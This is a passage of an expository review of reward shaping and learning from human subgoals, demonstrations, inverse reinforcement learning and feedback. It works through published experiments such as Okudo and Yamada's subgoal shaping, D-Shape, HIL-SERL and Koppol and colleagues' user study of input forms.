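The strict order is also a problem when there are two good routes, because an agent that bypasses the first subgoal gets no credit for the second. Okudo and Yamada define a partial order, in which different subgoals can follow the same one, and note that only the function c would have to change. Their experiments used only single sequences.

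### What happens at the end of an episode

The terminal-state condition requires the potential to be 0 when an episode ends. Okudo and Yamada's proof sums over endless trajectories, where the question doesn't arise, and the algorithm they print has no step that resets the potential. An agent that reaches n subgoals and finishes in N steps therefore keeps an extra γᴺnη. If the goal's reward is R, its return is

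γᴺ⁻¹(R + γnη).

So the missing reset has the same effect as giving agents a larger reward at the goal if they got there through the subgoals. This can make a detour worthwhile if the subgoals lie off the shortest path, but not pacing back and forth, because each subgoal counts only once and every extra step still reduces the return.

With η = 0.01, two subgoals and a goal worth 1, the prize rises from 1 to 1.0198. At γ = 0.99, that increase makes a detour of one extra step worthwhile, but not a detour of two. On a grid, any two routes between the same cells differ by an even number of steps, so a detour adds at least two, and the best route doesn't change if every move succeeds. This is only approximate in the four-room grid, where a third of the moves don't go as intended. With η = 1, the prize becomes 2.98, and a detour of up to 108 steps would be worthwhile.

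The agent also keeps its potential when it reaches the time limit. In the four-room grid, that limit is 1,000 steps, and by then discounting has reduced 2η to less than a millionth.

Resetting the potential restores the guarantee but reduces the reward for the last step to R − nη. With R = 1 and two subgoals, the agent would receive −1 for reaching the goal if η = 1, and 0.98 if η = 0.01. A small η therefore removes most of the problem with or without the reset. This fits Okudo and Yamada's finding that the best η in both the grid and pinball tasks was a hundredth of the goal's reward.

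### Demonstrations as a potential

A demonstration covers more states than a list of subgoals and also shows an action in each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) uses demonstrations to define a potential over state-action pairs. The potential is high if the demonstrator took that action in a similar state and low otherwise.

To measure similarity between a state s and a demonstrated state s_d, they use a bell curve. In its simplest form, with every state variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

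g(s, s_d) = exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

where ‖s − s_d‖ is the distance between the two states and σ sets how far the influence of a demonstration reaches. The potential Φ(s, a) is the highest similarity between s and any state in which the person took action a. If they never took it, the potential is 0.

Suppose a person demonstrates only the first two steps in the corridor, moving right from cells 0 and 1. After rescaling, neighbouring cells are 0.25 apart. With σ = 0.2, the value Brys and colleagues used for balancing a pole on a cart, "right" has a potential of 1 in cells 0 and 1, 0.86 in cell 2 and 0.54 in cell 3. "Left" has a potential of 0 everywhere. The demonstration therefore also guides the agent in cells where the person demonstrated no action. With σ = 0.02, the potential for "right" drops to 0.21 in cell 2 and almost 0 in cell 3. The best width σ depends on the task, as does the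 best height for the potential, which Brys and colleagues kept at 1.

They use the potential as a shaping reward, as the agent's initial estimates, or both. When the potential sets the initial estimates in the corridor, a full demonstration makes "right" start at 1 in every cell and "left" at 0, so the agent sets off to the right. But it may lose this bias quickly. If it tries "left" in cell 2, it lands in a cell where "right" has an estimate of 1, and the estimate for "left" in cell 2 moves towards 0.99. The potential is equally high all along the demonstrated path, so it gives the agent a direction but no measure of progress. A staircase of subgoals measures progress but doesn't give the agent a direction.

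When the potential is used as a shaping reward, it needs the correction that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan added to potentials over actions. Without the correction, the agent would learn to avoid the demonstrated action, because stepping right from cell 2 and then right again earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, whereas stepping left and then right earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99.

Because the potential takes the maximum over all samples, it also doesn't reflect how often the person took each action. If they went right from cell 2 ninety-nine times and left once, both actions have a potential of 1. One mistake in a long demonstration can therefore stop the potential from favouring the right action in nearby states too. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) replaces the similarity formula with a generative model, which learns what typical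 demonstration data look like.

A poor demonstration does no lasting harm because the task keeps its own reward, and this is the method's main attraction. But somebody has to supply that reward function, even if a sparse one is enough.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

When nobody can write down even a sparse reward, a program can try to infer one from demonstrations. The usual approach is to describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as its length or the number of turns, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program then looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a sensible choice.

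People are not perfectly consistent, so often no set of weights makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by predicting probabilities. If f is the list of a trajectory's feature counts and θ the list of weights, then

P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with reward.

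For example, a driver might have three routes home that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 left turns. Over seven trips, the driver makes four left turns, an average of 0.57 per trip. The program starts with a weight of 0 for a turn, which makes all three routes equally likely and predicts one turn per trip. This is too high, so the program lowers the weight. The update is proportional to the observed average minus the predicted one, here 0.57 − 1 = −0.43. At a weight of −0.43, the prediction is 0.72, which is still too high. The program stops at −0.69, where each extra turn halves a route's probability. The three routes then have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which give the observed average of 4/7 of a turn per trip.

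The program would find the same weight if the driver had made five trips with no turns and two trips with two turns each, because the total would still be four turns. Many distributions over routes match a given average, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. Any other choice would build in a preference between routes that the feature averages do not support.

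The program has to assign probabilities by comparing whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues show what goes wrong if it compares actions at each junction instead. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share a first stretch of road before they divide. The program gives each road at the first junction 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A driver who used all three routes equally often would then seem to dislike the separate one.

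Real tasks have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end states to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent would visit each state. They applied it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments and 22 features. On trips not used for training, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

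### Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

A demonstration shows what a person did but not why, so it is consistent with many reward functions. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Walking straight to the end of the corridor is the best policy whether the agent gets 1 at the goal, gets 5 at the goal, or loses 1 per step.

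The shaping theorem shows that shaping a reward with any potential function leaves the best policy unchanged. A demonstration of the best policy therefore fits every one of the resulting rewards, so the original reward cannot be recovered from it.

Predicting probabilities removes some of the ambiguity. In the driver's case, a weight of 0 predicts seven turns in seven trips, so the four observed turns rule it out. But if each left turn also takes the driver past a school, the program can't tell whether the driver dislikes turns or schools. A potential function that changes every route's reward by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. If the driver never turned left, the weight would go towards minus infinity, so perfectly consistent behaviour would show the direction of a preference but not its strength.

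When several rewards fit a demonstration, the choice between them doesn't matter if the agent only has to repeat what the person did in the same situation. Ziebart and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Abbeel and Ng that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, an agent that matches the person's average feature counts earns the same reward as the person on average, whatever the true weights. The choice does matter when the situation changes. In the corridor, a penalty per step and a reward in cell 4 both fit the original demonstration, but if someone opens a second exit in cell 1, an agent with the penalty leaves through it at once, while an agent with the reward in cell 4 walks past it.

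If the task has its own reward, a recovered reward function can serve as a potential, which limits the damage it can do. *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) recovers a weighted sum of features from demonstrations and uses it this way. However, a good potential should resemble the value function, and a reward need not. If the program recovered the corridor's true reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, that reward would not help as a potential in cells 0 to 2. The method needs features that change steadily along the way. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) found that similarity-based shaping captured local information well, while shaping through a recovered reward could better withstand bad demonstrations.

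### Treating every input as a choice

In Ziebart's formula, a demonstration is a choice among trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this idea to almost anything a person does in front of a robot. To use this account, a programmer has to specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Input | The person's options | What each option stands for |
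|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Evaluative feedback | Reward or punishment | Reward: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |
| Written instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal weight |
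| Hand-written reward function | Every reward function the programmer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training situations |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on |

If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for (or the average reward, if it stands for several), the probability that the person picks c is

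P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always picking the best. Jeon and colleagues show that this is the most evenly spread distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. After each choice, the program multiplies the probability of every candidate reward function by the probability it gives to that choice.

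Subgoals fit easily into their list, though it doesn't include them. The options would be the states a person could name, and naming cell 2 would stand for all the successful trajectories that pass through it.

Because every input goes through the same formula, we can compare how much information each provides. Suppose there are four routes, and a person wants the robot to use one of them. The right route has a reward of 1 and the others 0. The program starts by assigning each route an equal probability of being right, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. If the person always chooses perfectly, one demonstration identifies the right route and removes both bits. A comparison between routes A and B removes less. If the person picks A, the program can rule out B, but not C or D, because someone who wanted either of those would have picked between A and B at random. A now has a probability of 1/2,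 and C and D have 1/4 each. That leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so the comparison has removed half a bit, a quarter of what the demonstration did.

The advantage depends on the person's reliability. At β = 2.2, the person demonstrates the right route 75% of the time and gets a comparison between the right route and a wrong one correct 90% of the time. The demonstration removes 0.79 bits and the comparison 0.27. If the person has trouble with the controls, β may be lower for demonstrations but not for comparisons. At β = 0.69, they demonstrate the right route only 40% of the time, and the demonstration removes just 0.08 bits, less than a third of what the comparison removes at β = 2.2.

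Demonstrations also become less useful once the program knows the best route, whereas a comparison between two worse routes can still show how much the person minds each one's faults. Jeon and colleagues found this pattern with simulated people in 25-by-25 grids, where the reward depended on the cells' colours. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly at first and then added little, while comparisons took longer but eventually gave a more precise estimate. Starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons worked best. The simulated people never made mistakes, and the program chose the most informative questions, so real people would probably provide less information per answer.

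Another advantage of comparisons is that the program has a record of the options the person chose between. With a demonstration, it has to assume what the options were. If it assumes that the person could have shown any route, but the person didn't know about a shortcut, it will infer that they dislike the shortcut.

The formula also has no term for the person's effort. Someone may switch a robot off because pressing a button is easier than guiding its arm, and the program would treat this as a judgement about the two behaviours. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that their account could include a trade-off between reward and effort. They also note that a program could weigh how demanding each kind of question is before asking it. Both extensions need measurements of how hard each form of input is for people, which the account can't supply.

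Systematic error is a harder problem. The formula allows for slips through β, but it assumes the person is always most likely to choose the best option. Suppose someone wants the robot to take route A but wrongly believes it is closed, and so demonstrates route B every time. Each demonstration then strengthens the wrong conclusion. At β = 2.2, it multiplies the odds that the person prefers B to A by 9, so after three demonstrations the program rates B 729 times as likely as A.

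A programmer who knows about an error in advance can build it into the model of the person. The table's entry for punishment does this by assuming that people judge a robot against their expectations. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. They tested one such mismatch, again in simulation, with a program that assumed people choose deliberately between correcting a robot and switching it off. The program did worst when the simulated people chose between the two at random.

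## Training experiments: agents that learn from people's subgoals and demonstrations

In 2021, Okudo and Yamada tested subgoals on three simulated tasks: the four-room grid, the pinball maze and a robot arm that must grasp a box and carry it to a target position. They ran each task with both subgoal potentials from the previous section, the one with a fixed η and the one whose values a program learns.

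### Where people put their subgoals

For the two navigation tasks, Okudo and Yamada recruited ten people aged 23 to 60, half of them graduate students in computer science. The participants read an explanation of subgoals and then marked two in each task on a web page. Okudo and Yamada fixed the number at two because the best route through the grid passes through two hallways, so the participants decided only where to divide the task.

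Half of the participants put a subgoal in a hallway. Almost all the grid subgoals were in the two right-hand rooms, which suggests most people had the same route in mind. In pinball, the subgoals clustered around four places where the route branches.

The arm was harder to handle with a web page, so five people with no expertise in computer science watched a film of the arm failing and typed an explanation of how to do the task. In a preliminary test, some people had said they didn't know how to teach a robot, so Okudo and Yamada asked the participants to teach it as they would teach a child. Participants could give any number of subgoals, but all five gave the same two: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the box, then grasp it.

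That agreement is encouraging, but the agent can't use a typed sentence directly. It observes the arm and the box as a list of 25 numbers, so a programmer has to translate "grasp the box" into conditions on those numbers. That work should count when we judge how easy subgoals are to supply.

### How fast the agents learned

The experiments compared people's subgoals with three alternatives. One used randomly chosen states as subgoals, with the same kind of potential. Another, naive shaping, used people's subgoals but gave a positive potential only to the subgoal states. The third had no shaping. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

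| Task and standard | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, fixed η: episodes to get under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Four rooms, learned potential: episodes to get under 50 steps | 33.0 | 36.3 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| Pinball, learned potential: episodes to get under 500 steps | 115.3 | 147.3 | 163 | 157 |
| Robot arm, fixed η: epochs to reach 60% success | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

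With a fixed η in the four rooms, people's subgoals saved 18 episodes compared with no shaping. Random subgoals, which were two cells picked at random, saved 16, about 90% as many. In pinball, random subgoals gave about a third of the benefit of people's subgoals, and on the arm they made learning slower than no shaping.

The averages of 175 and 189 on the arm are probably too low because of the cut-off at 200 epochs. The same applies to pinball, where each run lasted at most 200 episodes.

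A full run of 1,000 episodes in the four rooms took Okudo and Yamada several tens of seconds on a desktop computer, so cutting 18 episodes saves a second or two. A run on the arm took several hours. Cutting 35 of its 200 epochs could easily save more time than the few minutes someone needs to type two subgoals, though perhaps not enough to make up for the programmer's time as well.

### Which differences were significant

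In the four-rooms task with a learned potential, people's subgoals and random subgoals both beat no shaping at every threshold. Naive shaping was significantly worse than every other method. People's subgoals significantly beat random ones at the 300- and 50-step thresholds, but not at the 500- or 100-step thresholds. No two methods differed significantly in final performance, as one would expect from the shaping theorem.

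I would not read too much into the significant results for people against random, because of what the tests count as evidence.

The gap at 50 steps is 3.3 episodes, while the standard deviation across runs of the same method is 10 or 11. A gap this small can be significant only if every training run counts as a separate observation. Each method had 1,000 runs, but there were only ten participants and ten random pairs of subgoals. The runs are good evidence that these ten people's subgoals worked better than these ten random pairs. Whether another ten people's subgoals would also beat another ten random pairs depends on how much people differ, which the published averages don't show because they pool all the participants.

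In pinball, people's subgoals were significantly better than all three alternatives at 2,000, 1,000 and 500 steps. At 3,000 steps, the paper's text reports a significant advantage over random subgoals, but its table of test results lists that comparison as not significant. The means and standard deviations fit the table better.

A larger disagreement concerns the paper's main claim, made in the abstract, that the subgoal method learned more efficiently than all the others. The discussion adds a comparison with an older method by Grześ and Kudenko, in which a person assigns every state to one of a few groups and a program learns a value for each group. The older method did better than the subgoal method on the four-rooms and pinball tasks but worse on the arm task.

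Okudo and Yamada consider the comparison unfair because assigning every state to a group takes far more knowledge than naming two states. That is true of the arm, but the assignment is much easier when someone can find a short rule for it. In the four rooms, "each room is a group" is about as easy to say as naming two subgoals. In pinball, they made the groups by dividing up the range of possible states, and even these groups did better than people's subgoals.

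### When human knowledge matters

Okudo and Yamada explain the differences between tasks by how often a random state lies on an optimal path. About 65% of random states did in the four rooms, 20% in pinball and 0% on the arm. A grid has many shortest routes, which together cover most of its cells. The five-cell corridor is an extreme case, since every cell lies on the only route and a random subgoal is always on it.

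This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't fully explain why random pairs gave most of the benefit in the four rooms. If the two random states are drawn independently, both lie on an optimal path only 42% of the time in the four rooms (0.65²) and 4% of the time in pinball (0.2²). Pairs with one state off the path must have helped in the four rooms too, perhaps because a detour in a small grid adds only a few steps.

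The arm's result is harder to explain. An agent that never reaches its first subgoal has a potential of 0, so it receives no shaping reward and should learn as fast as an agent without shaping. But with random subgoals, the arm took 175 epochs instead of 110. Either the arm reached some of the random subgoals, which drew it away from the box, or much of the gap is chance. In the companion study with learned potentials, each curve for the arm averages only five training runs.

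In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Reward Shaping with Human Subgoals*, Okudo concludes that this kind of shaping improves on the standard algorithm when the subgoals lie on an optimal trajectory. The teacher then needs to know a good route but doesn't need the skill to follow it. For example, someone who can't control a pinball with small pushes may still see which way it should go.

This also suggests a quick check that a programmer could do before asking anyone for subgoals, which is to sample states and estimate what share lie on good routes. If the share is high, random subgoals may do nearly as well as people's. But the estimate requires some good routes, which the agent is supposed to find.

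### Choosing the size of the bonus

A person who names two subgoals doesn't say how much each is worth. The best fixed η was a hundredth of the goal's reward, or 0.01 in the grid and 100 in pinball.

In the grid, a trained agent needs about 25 steps, so if two subgoals divide its route into equal parts, reaching each one raises the true value by about 0.07 at a discount factor of 0.99. An η of 1 is therefore about 14 times too large, and 0.01 is about seven times too small. Setting η too low seems to do less harm than setting it too high.

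The poor results of naive shaping may partly come from the same problem. In the study with learned potentials, Okudo and Yamada tried values of 1, 10 and 100 for the naive method in the grid and chose 1. Since this was the smallest value they tried, an even smaller one, such as the 0.01 that suited the counting potential, might have done better. The average for naive shaping also differed greatly between the two studies, at 376 and 59.6 episodes, although the agents without shaping were almost equally fast in both.

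These results show that the wrong η can still slow an agent down, which qualifies Jeon and colleagues' finding that potential-based rewards on a humanoid robot were less sensitive to scale than ordinary bonuses.

Okudo and Yamada (2023), in *Learning Potential in Subgoal-based Reward Shaping*, return to the version in which a program learns the scale. They point out that the right η depends on the task's reward function, which may be unknown. Participants' subgoals again did better than random ones. The learned potential did better than a fixed one in tasks that mix positive and negative rewards, but it did not make learning more efficient in tasks that give a penalty for every step.

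That limitation casts doubt on a 2021 result, in which the learned potential seemed to help on the arm task. The task has exactly such a reward, −1 per step until the arm succeeds. Agents with the learned potential reached 60% success about 30 epochs sooner than agents without shaping, and their final success rate was 67% against 63%. Each average came from only five runs, so the advantage may have been luck or something particular to the arm.

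### The untested assumption about effort

Okudo and Yamada's assumption that subgoals are easier to give than trajectories is plausible, but their 2021 experiments did not compare the effort involved, because no participants gave demonstrations. The abstract of the 2023 paper also starts from the premise that trajectories are difficult to acquire in some domains, and it reports results only on how agents learn.

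Their experience collecting the subgoals suggests that the answer depends on the task. People who could click on a hallway had a visible structure to guide them, while some of those asked about the arm had no idea what to write at first. Okudo and Yamada expect people would be unsure where to put subgoals in a single empty room, and suggest that demonstrations may suit such tasks better.

There is some evidence that many people lack the skill to control a robot. *On the Ability to Provide Demonstrations on a UAS* (Scott, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 90 untrained people used a tablet to fly a small drone through an obstacle course. After a short lesson, each person flew the course three times, going around a pole, through a hula hoop and back to the start. The first flights had so many crashes and errors that the researchers treated them as practice and analysed the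 second flights.

Even with outliers excluded, the second flights took between 14.6 and 58.1 seconds. People under 30 took 24.3 seconds, compared with 35.1 for older people. Those who played more than three hours of video games a week took 24.3 seconds, compared with 33.4 for the rest. People who said flying made them nervous were 7.5 seconds slower than those who didn't. Telling half the participants that the drone was expensive and the other half that it was a toy made no difference.

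Slow flights may still be good demonstrations. None of the factors that predicted speed predicted collisions or other errors, and the older participants seemed to be flying more carefully. Nobody trained an agent on the flights, so it is unclear whose would have been most useful. Participants also improved quickly with practice, and the differences between them had shrunk by the third flight, so the initial difficulty of the controls may matter less when a task needs many demonstrations.

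### Shaping with one imperfect demonstration

If demonstrations vary this much in quality, a method that uses them should tolerate bad ones. Brys and colleagues designed their similarity-based potential in 2015 with this in mind. They compared it with Human-Agent Transfer, an earlier method that summarises demonstrations as rules and uses them to guide the agent's early learning. They reported that shaping needed fewer demonstrations, coped better with poor ones and learned much faster.

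*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration, which can leave out the actions. This is useful when a person demonstrates with their own hands, because a robot can't copy the movements of human muscles but can try to reproduce the sequence of states.

At each step, the method gives the agent its own state and a target, which is the state that the demonstrator reached next. The agent's potential is minus the distance between the two. If someone demonstrates the walk from cell 0 to cell 4 in the corridor, the agent starts in cell 0 with cell 1 as its target, so its potential is −1. After the agent's first action, the target moves to cell 2. If the agent stepped right, the distance is still 1 and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. If it bumped into the wall instead, the distance grows to 2 and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8.

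The program also learns from missed targets, using a technique called hindsight relabelling. After an episode, it stores extra copies of the agent's steps, replacing the original targets with states the agent reached. A step that failed to reach cell 1 may then serve as an example of how to reach some other cell. The task's own reward stays the same in these copies, and only the shaping reward has to be recalculated.

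The target becomes part of the state, as the count of subgoals did in the previous section. Wang and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, so the shaping theorem applies and a bad demonstration can only slow the agent's learning.

The researchers tested the method in empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells. The agent started in one corner, had to reach the opposite one, and lost 1 point per step. No people took part, and the researchers made the demonstrations themselves, one for each of four levels of quality. The optimal one followed two edges of the grid to the goal. The other three ended 2, 4 and 6 steps from the goal in the two smaller grids, and 4, 8 and 12 steps from it in the largest.

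With the optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and three other methods that use demonstrations, with 30 training runs for each method. Wang and colleagues present the results as learning curves and give no figure for the speed-up. One of the three was a version of Brys and colleagues' shaping adapted to demonstrations without actions, so it lacked much of the information that the original uses.

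D-Shape also reached the best possible return with all three flawed demonstrations. These were fairly easy tests, however, because in an empty grid with the goal in the far corner, every cell lies on some shortest route from the start. A direct walk to any wrong end point is therefore also the start of a perfect route. Even the worst demonstration correctly covers 12 of the shortest route's 18 steps in the smallest grid, and 46 of 58 in the largest. A person who wanders or goes the wrong way round an obstacle would make a different kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues tested some other flaws, including missing states, but suggest grids with obstacles as future work.

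Removing parts of the method showed that most of its speed gain came from the shaping reward and the rest from relabelling. An agent given the demonstrator's states without either one learned no faster than Q-learning.

The experiments also include an ordinary bonus, which adds a penalty for distance from the demonstrator's state to the task's reward. With a well-chosen weight, the agent also reached the best return with all four demonstrations, though more slowly than with D-Shape. When Wang and colleagues varied the weight, one of the three weights they show made the agent move away from the best return, because the penalty had changed which policy was best. The bonus is therefore safe only with a suitable weight, and finding one takes extra training runs.

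### Demonstrating only the difficult parts

A full demonstration wastes some of a person's time if the agent can already do most of the task. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Shen (2018) use subgoals to find out which parts still need demonstrating. Their agent has to infer its reward function.

A person first gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the subgoals, which are states that every successful route must pass through, such as the door between two rooms. Okudo and Yamada's definition is looser and allows any state on a good route. The agent then tries to get from each subgoal to the next within a step limit, set at the minimum number of steps plus 5 to 20 more, depending on the task's difficulty. If the agent exceeds the limit, the person demonstrates only that stretch, and the program updates the reward function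 before the agent tries again.

The update uses a version of the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, with a neural network in place of a weighted sum of features. It raises the reward of states that the agent visits less often than the demonstrations do, and lowers the reward of states that it visits more often. The program also learns from the agent's failed attempts by favouring behaviour that differs from them. Extra demonstrations around a door tend to raise the reward there, which helps the agent find the door.

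A high reward at a door might also lead the agent to stop there, as the bonus in cell 2 did in the corridor. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop version of the paper by Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, lists staying in place among the agent's actions, so the agent can do this. Comparing visits offers some protection, because an agent that lingers visits the door more often than the demonstrator did, and the next update lowers the reward. But this correction happens during training and comes with no guarantee like that of the shaping theorem.

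Pan and Shen tested the method in grids with sides of 12, 16 and 32 cells and in a simulated car park with about 5,000 states. A human expert chose the subgoals. The demonstrations came from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to compute shortest paths, so they were perfect and took no human effort.

The method generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than the alternatives to reach a given performance. One alternative asked for a full new demonstration after each failure, and another learned only from full demonstrations collected in advance. In the largest grid, the agent at first took slightly longer routes than the one that received full demonstrations, but it reached similar performance with fewer demonstrated steps. Pan and Shen show these results as curves and do not give an overall figure for the reduction.

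The agent trained on demonstrations collected in advance had more data but did worse, which Pan and Shen attribute to its needing more rounds of training. They gave every method the same number of rounds, so part of the difference may come from the training schedule.

Random subgoals worked in the 12-by-12 grid and failed in the 16-by-16 one. Pan and Shen's explanation, which resembles Okudo and Yamada's, is that a random state in a small grid has a fair chance of being near a door. The two pairs used different learning methods and different definitions of a subgoal, which makes their agreement more convincing.

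The number of demonstrated steps is only a rough measure of human effort. It leaves out the time a person spends choosing subgoals, watching the agent fail and setting up the arm or car halfway through a task. In these simulations, a program could detect when the agent was struggling because it had the minimum number of steps for each stretch, but outside a simulation, a person would usually have to judge this by eye. Ten short demonstrations with interruptions might well be more tiring than two long ones with the same total number of steps.

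### Real robots that start from demonstrations

Reducing the number of trials is more valuable with physical robots, and recent systems for them keep the person involved after the first demonstrations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. A person first demonstrates a task, such as inserting a computer part, by steering the robot arm. The robot then practises, and the person takes over when it gets into difficulty.

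People supply the reward in this system by judging outcomes. Their examples of success and failure train a classifier, a program that detects from camera images whether the task is complete, and the reward comes from its output. The demonstrations go into the store of experience from which the agent learns, together with the person's corrections and the robot's own attempts, rather than becoming reward. They address the other problem with sparse reward, which is that an agent acting at random might never succeed.

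The robots learned their tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours of practice and succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as the comparison methods and worked 1.8 times as fast. An agent trained only by imitation tends to reproduce the demonstrator's hesitations, whereas one that discounts later rewards gets more reward by finishing sooner.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions. Its method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, corrections by human operators and the robot's own attempts. It also trains a value function to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and uses those estimates to label which recorded actions were improvements for the model to learn from. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and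 roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry.

This kind of value function serves the same purpose as a person's potential function in the corridor, but it learns its scores from recorded attempts and their outcomes. People only have to operate the robot and recognise success. Operating the robot still takes skill, and hours of operating it while watching for mistakes is different work from marking two cells in a grid.

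## Comparison experiments: which form of input people find easier

In 2021, Koppol and colleagues had 144 people recruited online each use four forms of input to find out which was easiest. Half of them taught a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land upright between two flags. The other half captioned photographs.

| Form | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a one-word caption |
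| Thumbs up or down | Judge a video of one flight | Judge one caption |
| Choosing | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a flight with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

Koppol and colleagues picked simple versions of each form and kept the screens and buttons as alike as they could, so that a clumsy interface would not skew the results. Participants answered five questions in each form. Each task had 72 participants, who between them saw the four forms in all 24 possible orders, so practice and fatigue should have affected every form equally.

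While they worked, participants also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, which measured their reaction times. They rated their confidence after each answer, and their mental effort on the Paas scale after each form of input.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Highest for marking; higher for choosing than for thumbs | Highest for marking |
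| Reaction to the circle | Slower when showing than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Time per answer | Longest for marking; longer for choosing than for showing or thumbs | Longest for marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for showing and thumbs than for choosing and marking | Highest for showing, then thumbs |
| Preference, best first | Showing, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, showing, marking |

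Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the order of preference. On both tasks, participants also found marking the most frustrating form, the most needlessly complex and the hardest to use.

According to the paper's abstract, showing and thumbs are the least taxing forms. The evidence for showing is weaker than this suggests, because its effort ratings did not differ significantly from those for choosing on either task. Showing did better than choosing on confidence and, on the lander task, on time.

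Participants also preferred a form of input that they found harder. They ranked choosing between two flights above giving a thumbs up or down, even though they rated it as more effort, took longer over it and felt less confident.

Koppol and colleagues had expected a form of input to become harder to use as the number of possible answers grows. Demonstration doesn't fit this, since even ten key presses, with four keys to choose from, allow more than a million different flights. They attribute this to people taking shortcuts. Someone flying the lander only has to decide which key to press next.

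### Why the two measures of load disagree

In the photograph task, participants rated marking as the hardest of the four forms, but they reacted to the circle fastest while marking. Taken at face value, the reaction times would mean that marking was the least taxing.

Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the harder questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. Another reason may be that people can look away from a slider or a grid without anything changing, but a lander keeps falling. The reaction times may therefore reflect how often a task leaves people's eyes and hands free, as well as how much memory it takes up. If so, the evidence that marking is the most taxing form comes from people's own ratings and the time they took.

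The paper also appears to contain a misprint. It reports test statistics of around 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁵ for the effort ratings and describes the results as highly significant, but statistics that close to zero would mean no difference. They are probably p-values printed in the wrong place. The conclusion is probably safe, because the separate tests between pairs of forms all point the same way.

### What the lander can't settle

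Giving demonstrations was easy partly because the lander was easy to fly. It had four controls, and the participants were 27 on average. In the drone study by Scott and colleagues, younger people and regular gamers flew faster, so older people using a more complicated machine might well rank the forms of input differently.

Koppol and colleagues report how confident people felt about their flights but not how many of the flights landed. Someone who felt confident but crashed would therefore count in favour of demonstration as much as someone who felt confident and landed well. They also didn't train an agent on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the easier forms of input gave better training data.

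The four forms did not include subgoals or potential functions. Marking the best part of a flight is the closest to naming a subgoal, because both require the person to pick out one point in a longer sequence of events. But a person marking a flight has to find the best part of behaviour that may be bad throughout, whereas naming a subgoal only requires thinking about the task. The result for marking is therefore a reason to doubt that detailed input is easy just because it takes only a few clicks, but it doesn't show that subgoals are hard to name.

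### Keyframes and whole trajectories

The closest test of subgoals against demonstrations is *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012), in which 34 students with no robotics experience taught a humanoid robot by moving its right arm by hand. With one method, the robot recorded the whole movement. With the other, it recorded the arm's position only when the student said "Record frame", and later joined these keyframes with a smooth curve.

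Each student taught two skills with each method. One skill had a definite goal, such as pushing a block through a hole or closing the lid of a box. The other was a gesture that had to look right, such as a salute or a throw. Students could watch the robot try the skill after each demonstration and then give another.

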